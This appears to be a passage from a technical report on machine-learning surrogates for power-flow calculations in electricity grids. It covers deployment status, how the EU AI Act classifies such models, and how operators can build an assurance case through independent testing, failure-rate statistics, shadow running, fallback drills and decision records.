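| Linear model with 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on earlier conditions | 67.1% | 0% |
| Threshold set by random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The calibrated threshold did worse than the plain linear model because it was set under conditions in which higher scores were still safe. A safety margin did not help either, because the linear model missed most of these overloads by more than 10%.

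The guarantee covers line overloads but not voltages, and a 15% limit on missed violations is too loose for most operators. With a 1% limit, the method had to solve every outage on the 118- and 300-bus grids. In another test on the 300-bus grid, a controller that minimised cost without regard to outages replaced the usual dispatch. The audited method then solved 84% of outages exactly, and 4.3% of the outages it left unchecked caused violations. The guarantee limits the share of missed violations but not their severity, so Manoharan suggests always solving the outages with the worst consequences.

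## What should be shown before a surrogate supports real network decisions

An operator has to decide whether to use a surrogate before relying on checks during operation. The evidence needed for that decision depends on whether the surrogate will be used only for research, to screen cases in a planning study, to advise control-room operators, or to change generator settings automatically.

### How far use has gone

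Most publicly documented power-flow surrogates are still research projects. Researchers working with the French operator RTE have compared physics-informed networks on small grids and used a Gaussian process to test automatic controllers. Others have tested models on recorded data from Hydro-Québec and the Slovenian operator ELES. None of these studies gave control-room staff a surrogate's outputs to use in live decisions.

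The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, lists machine-learning models for optimal power flow as a reliability project in its research roadmap for 2024 to 2028 (ERCOT, 2025). In a presentation on the programme, ERCOT's Kansal shows projects moving from white paper to proof of concept, pilot and formal approval, with points at which they can stop. ERCOT's *Grid Research, Innovation, and Transformation* features five recent proof-of-concept studies, none of which involves a learned power-flow model, and states that ERCOT's white papers and research partnerships are not endorsements.

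Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT and MIT are working together on machine learning for interconnection planning, which determines how new power plants and large customers can connect to the grid. A surrogate could help because interconnection studies require many power-flow calculations, but software that checks applications or prepares data could also help. The description alone does not show that the project uses a surrogate. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, funds AI tools for grid operations, interconnection studies and real-time support for operators. That description does not show that the programme uses surrogates either.

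Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's regulator ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings, although the headline calls it an audit. The uses mentioned in the article include predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation and freeing up connection capacity for large customers, but the article does not describe any of them as a power-flow surrogate.

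Anderson and colleagues found few, if any, machine-learning tools for outage analysis in control rooms in August 2024. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Later accounts such as this give no clear sign of a change, although operators do not publish everything they use.

### When the EU AI Act applies

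The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing and operating electricity supply. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a component is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same surrogate could therefore be high-risk at one network company and not at another.

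*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the European Union's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not meet the first criterion.

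The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, before this change. The table shows how the Commission would classify four uses of AI in electricity grids.

| Use | High-risk? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
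| Warning the control room of a likely outage, as one of several safety measures | No | Not essential for safe operation |
| Forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |

These examples suggest which surrogates would be high-risk, although none of them is a power-flow surrogate. A surrogate that gives extra warnings while a conventional solver still checks every outage resembles the second example and would probably not be high-risk. If the surrogate selects which outages the solver checks, it is much harder to argue that the surrogate is not essential. Advising a human operator does not automatically exempt a surrogate, since the first example also supports human decisions.

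The reasoning for the second example is incomplete. The Commission notes that a false warning does not cause an outage, but a surrogate's more serious error is failing to warn, which is harmless only if another safety measure would catch the problem.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but Secure Privacy (2026) expects authorities to start from them. It reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in electricity supply apply from 2 December 2027, moved from the original date of August 2026. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An operator that retrains a surrogate for a new topology would have to judge whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

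Systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. For now, operators have to design their own tests of accuracy and robustness.

### Guidance in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operation, the American Public Power Association reports. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, completed a technical brochure on the subject in 2024. Both documents are advisory, but operators are required to assess the grid every 30 minutes, and a control room remains responsible for that assessment even if a surrogate performs part of it.

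### The decision and the cost of an error

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. It should begin with the specific decision that the surrogate will influence, such as choosing which of 10,000 outages go to the exact solver every five minutes, rather than a general task like predicting voltages. In this example, the most serious failure is never sending the solver an outage that would break a limit.

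The operator can then estimate how often such a failure would matter. Suppose the surrogate misses ten violations in every run, each caused by the breakdown of a different component, and each component breaks down once in ten years on average. About once a year, one of these breakdowns will cause an overload that nobody prepared for. If the operator will accept only one such overload in 100 years, the surrogate may miss an average of 0.1 violations per run, or one per 100,000 calculations.

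This estimate is optimistic because it treats breakdowns and prediction errors as unrelated. Storms and heat waves make breakdowns more likely and can also push the grid into conditions where the surrogate is less accurate.

### The permitted operating range

The assurance case should list the conditions under which the operator may use the surrogate, in a form that a program can check before each run. These conditions include the lines that may be out of service, the lowest and highest total demand, the available generators and the version of the grid data. The list must also cover conditions that the surrogate does not receive as inputs, such as outages if it receives only loads.

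The permitted range should usually be narrower than the training range because errors tend to be largest near its edges, as Venzke and colleagues found for DC dispatch. But with a narrower range, the conventional solver has to take over more often.

### Independent test cases

People who did not train the model should choose and solve the test cases, and the developers should not see those cases until the model is final. Recorded test cases should be more recent than the training data, since the combination of lines in service keeps changing. Splitting the same records at random would hide errors caused by these changes, because almost identical states would appear in both training and testing.

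Normal operation produces few disturbances, so engineers have to add outages and heavily stressed cases to the test set. They should also keep cases that have no solution, and count it as a failure if the surrogate returns a voltage for such a case without a warning. When a conventional solver does not converge, engineers should try other starting points before they label the case unsolvable.

Some tests should use measurements instead of solver results, to reveal errors in the grid data that the surrogate and the solver share.

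### How many tests without a failure

If a surrogate fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 3,000 tests put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the estimated failure rate, which still allows ten failures per 10,000 calculations. If one test fails, reaching the same limit takes about 4,700 tests in total, and if three fail, it takes about 7,800. The operator has to set the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the limit too low.

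A failure rate of 0.1% can be far too high. A control room that checks 9,000 outages every five minutes makes about 2.6 million calculations a day, of which about 2,600 could fail. In the earlier example, only 50 of 10,000 outages would cause a violation. A 0.1% rate would permit ten failures, and if all ten were missed violations, the surrogate would miss one violation in five.

Engineers can measure the miss rate directly by testing only cases with a violation. If the surrogate detects the violation in all 300 such cases, the miss rate is at most about 1%. When violations make up 0.5% of cases, finding 300 of them takes about 60,000 exact solutions. At 35 milliseconds each, they take 35 minutes on one processor core. The stricter target of one miss per 100,000 calculations requires about 300,000 tests without a miss, which take about three hours.

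It is harder to make the tests independent and representative. The table shows what 3,000 tests without a failure can establish in three situations.

| Test cases | Rate in question | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent cases | All cases | 0.1% |
| 3,000 independent cases, 30 of them stressed | Stressed cases only | 9.5% |
| 300 outages at each of ten operating points, where the surrogate gets all 300 right or all 300 wrong | Operating points | 26% |

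The last row is an extreme case, but some dependence is normal, since all outages at one operating point share the same demand and generation. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outages per operating point and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With m = 300 and a correlation of only 0.05, 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.6%. For the same computing time, testing more operating points with fewer outages at each gives better evidence.

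Repeated attempts to pass the tests also weaken the evidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer submits 20 such models and each is tested on a separate set of 3,000, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The assurance case should therefore report every model that the operator tested, including those that failed.

### Comparison with simpler methods

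The surrogate should be compared with the DC approximation, linear regression and the existing solver on the same cases, using the score that matters for the decision. The solver should have a good starting point and as many processor cores as the price of the surrogate's hardware would buy. The surrogate's run time should include its checks and the fallback.

Average scores can hide which violations each method misses. Suppose a surrogate misses 40 of 5,000 violations and the DC approximation misses 60, with 30 missed by both. The surrogate then misses ten violations that the DC approximation would have caught. If a case goes to the solver whenever either method flags it, only 30 violations remain undetected. Running both methods would take little extra time because the DC approximation is so fast, but it could produce more false alarms than running the surrogate alone.

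### Shadow running

In shadow running, the surrogate receives live data alongside the existing solver, but nobody acts on its answers. This can reveal problems that a prepared test set leaves out, such as missing measurements, delayed line-status updates and differences in how two programs number the buses. After a real outage, engineers can also compare the surrogate's prediction with measurements.

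A year of runs at five-minute intervals gives 105,120 results, but most of them differ little from the run before. If a severe disturbance occurs once a year on average, there is also a 78% chance that a three-month trial will include none. Engineers should therefore also replay past disturbances through the complete system.

Shadow running also cannot test how a dispatch surrogate performs after its own decisions have changed the grid, because the existing optimiser still chooses the generator settings. Before the surrogate controls anything, it needs a closed-loop test in a simulator, where its settings determine the next state.

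### Fallback drills and changes to the grid

A fallback that nobody uses can stop working unnoticed. In a drill, the operator should disable the surrogate during a busy period, or make the checks reject every answer, and measure how long the conventional calculation takes to cover all outages. Other drills can supply a wrong line status or stop the data feed. Control-room staff should take part because they need to know which results are missing while the fallback runs.

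Test results apply only to the model version and range of grid conditions that the engineers tested. A new line, a changed line rating, retrained weights or a software update can invalidate them. Engineers usually know about a new line long in advance, so they can prepare training and test cases before it enters service. At 35 milliseconds per exact solution, 3,000 new test cases take less than two minutes, so repeating the test after every change is practical. Each repetition should use new cases, because developers can otherwise tune the model to the old ones.

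### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

After an incident, investigators need to know what the surrogate received, what it returned and what the operator did with the answer. Wilden quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct this for their AI systems.

The records needed for a power-flow surrogate are the input state, the line statuses, the versions of the model and grid data, the output, the results of each check, and the operator's action. Saving every predicted state for 9,000 outages on a 6,717-bus grid, with four eight-byte numbers per bus, would take about 1.9 gigabytes per run, or 560 gigabytes a day. Saving only the intact state takes about 62 megabytes a day, and engineers can recompute the predictions if they also keep the exact model and the list of outages.

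A recomputed prediction can differ slightly from the original, for example because a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order. If the prediction is very close to a limit, it could change from safe to unsafe. The system should therefore also save which outages it flagged at the time. Investigators can run the conventional solver on the saved state to check whether the surrogate was wrong, which is usually more useful than an explanation of its internal calculations.

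### Evidence for each role

The table suggests how much evidence to require for each role. Each row adds to the requirements of the one above it.

| Role | Remaining protection if the surrogate misses a violation | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening cases in a planning study | Later studies | Independent tests, comparison with simple methods, and exact solutions for a random sample of the cases screened out |
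| Giving extra warnings beside a solver that checks everything | The solver's results | Shadow running to measure false alarms, and records of each warning |
| Choosing which outages the solver checks | Random audits and protective relays | A miss rate derived from the cost of errors, separate tests for stressed conditions, and fallback drills |
| Changing generator settings automatically | A separate check of the settings and protective relays | Closed-loop tests, and an exact power flow before every change |

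Good performance in an easier role is not enough reason to move a surrogate to a more demanding one. Even if its extra warnings were accurate for months, engineers would know little about the violations it would miss if the solver no longer checked every outage, unless they had used the solver's results to track its misses throughout that period.

### Whether conventional methods face the same standard

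Some methods already in use would have difficulty passing these tests. The DC approximation, which US market operators use for dispatch, does not show when voltage is about to collapse, and Newton-Raphson can fail to solve cases that have a solution. In some tests, GENCO's results had a smaller power imbalance than those of the DC approximation. If an operator requires near-perfect test results from a surrogate but does not require any from the DC approximation, it may keep the less accurate method.

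Engineers also have good reasons to ask for more evidence from a neural network than from the DC approximation. The DC approximation's errors come from a few known assumptions, so engineers can estimate them without testing. For example, replacing the sine of an angle difference with the angle itself overstates the flow by 4.7% at 30 degrees and by less at smaller angles, on any grid. Further errors come from neglecting losses and voltage differences. No simple formula gives a neural network's error on an unfamiliar grid, and that error can exceed the DC approximation's, as Jolotia and Pareek found when they lengthened lines.

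A conventional AC solver checks the power balance of every answer before accepting it. A surrogate whose answers passed the same check, with the same tolerance, would deserve similar trust for that part of the calculation, but today's neural networks leave imbalances far above a solver's normal tolerance.

The fairest comparison depends on which method the surrogate replaces. A surrogate that replaces the DC approximation should beat it on the same cases, including unfamiliar ones, but need not match an exact solver. One that replaces the AC outage check must meet a much higher standard. If the surrogate only provides a starting point for the AC solver, the operator needs much less evidence of its accuracy, but should still confirm that the solver converges reliably and does not reach a low-voltage solution.
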